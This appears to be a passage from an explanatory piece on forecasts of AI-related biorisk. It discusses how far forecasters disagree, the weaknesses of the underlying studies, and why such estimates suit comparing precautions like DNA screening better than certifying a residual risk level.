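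Median forecasts can hide wide disagreement among forecasters. The intervals in the 2025 study's charts show the uncertainty of the median, which is much narrower than the spread of opinion. In the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in an earlier tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.01%, while the median biorisk expert put it at 1%. That question concerns a more extreme outcome, but the gap shows how much the choice of panel can affect a forecast. Opinions in the later survey moved closer together after participants saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts.

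Sceptics also doubt the studies that forecasters rely on. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes the existing research as new, often speculative and limited in its methods. The 2025 trial addresses part of that criticism because it was randomised and registered in advance. It does not help estimate how many people would attempt an attack, so Righetti has to base that estimate on historical cases and judgement. He accepts that past data can do little to validate forecasts of such rare events, and recommends simple models, explicit reasoning and a range of expert opinion.

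These weaknesses matter less for comparing precautions than for setting a limit measured in deaths. If the experts overestimated every figure in the influenza scenario tenfold, the precautions would still remove 89% of the added risk, but they would prevent only a tenth as many deaths. A government could reasonably use the survey to decide that DNA screening deserves early attention, but it would have much less justification for using it to certify that the remaining risk was 0.4%.
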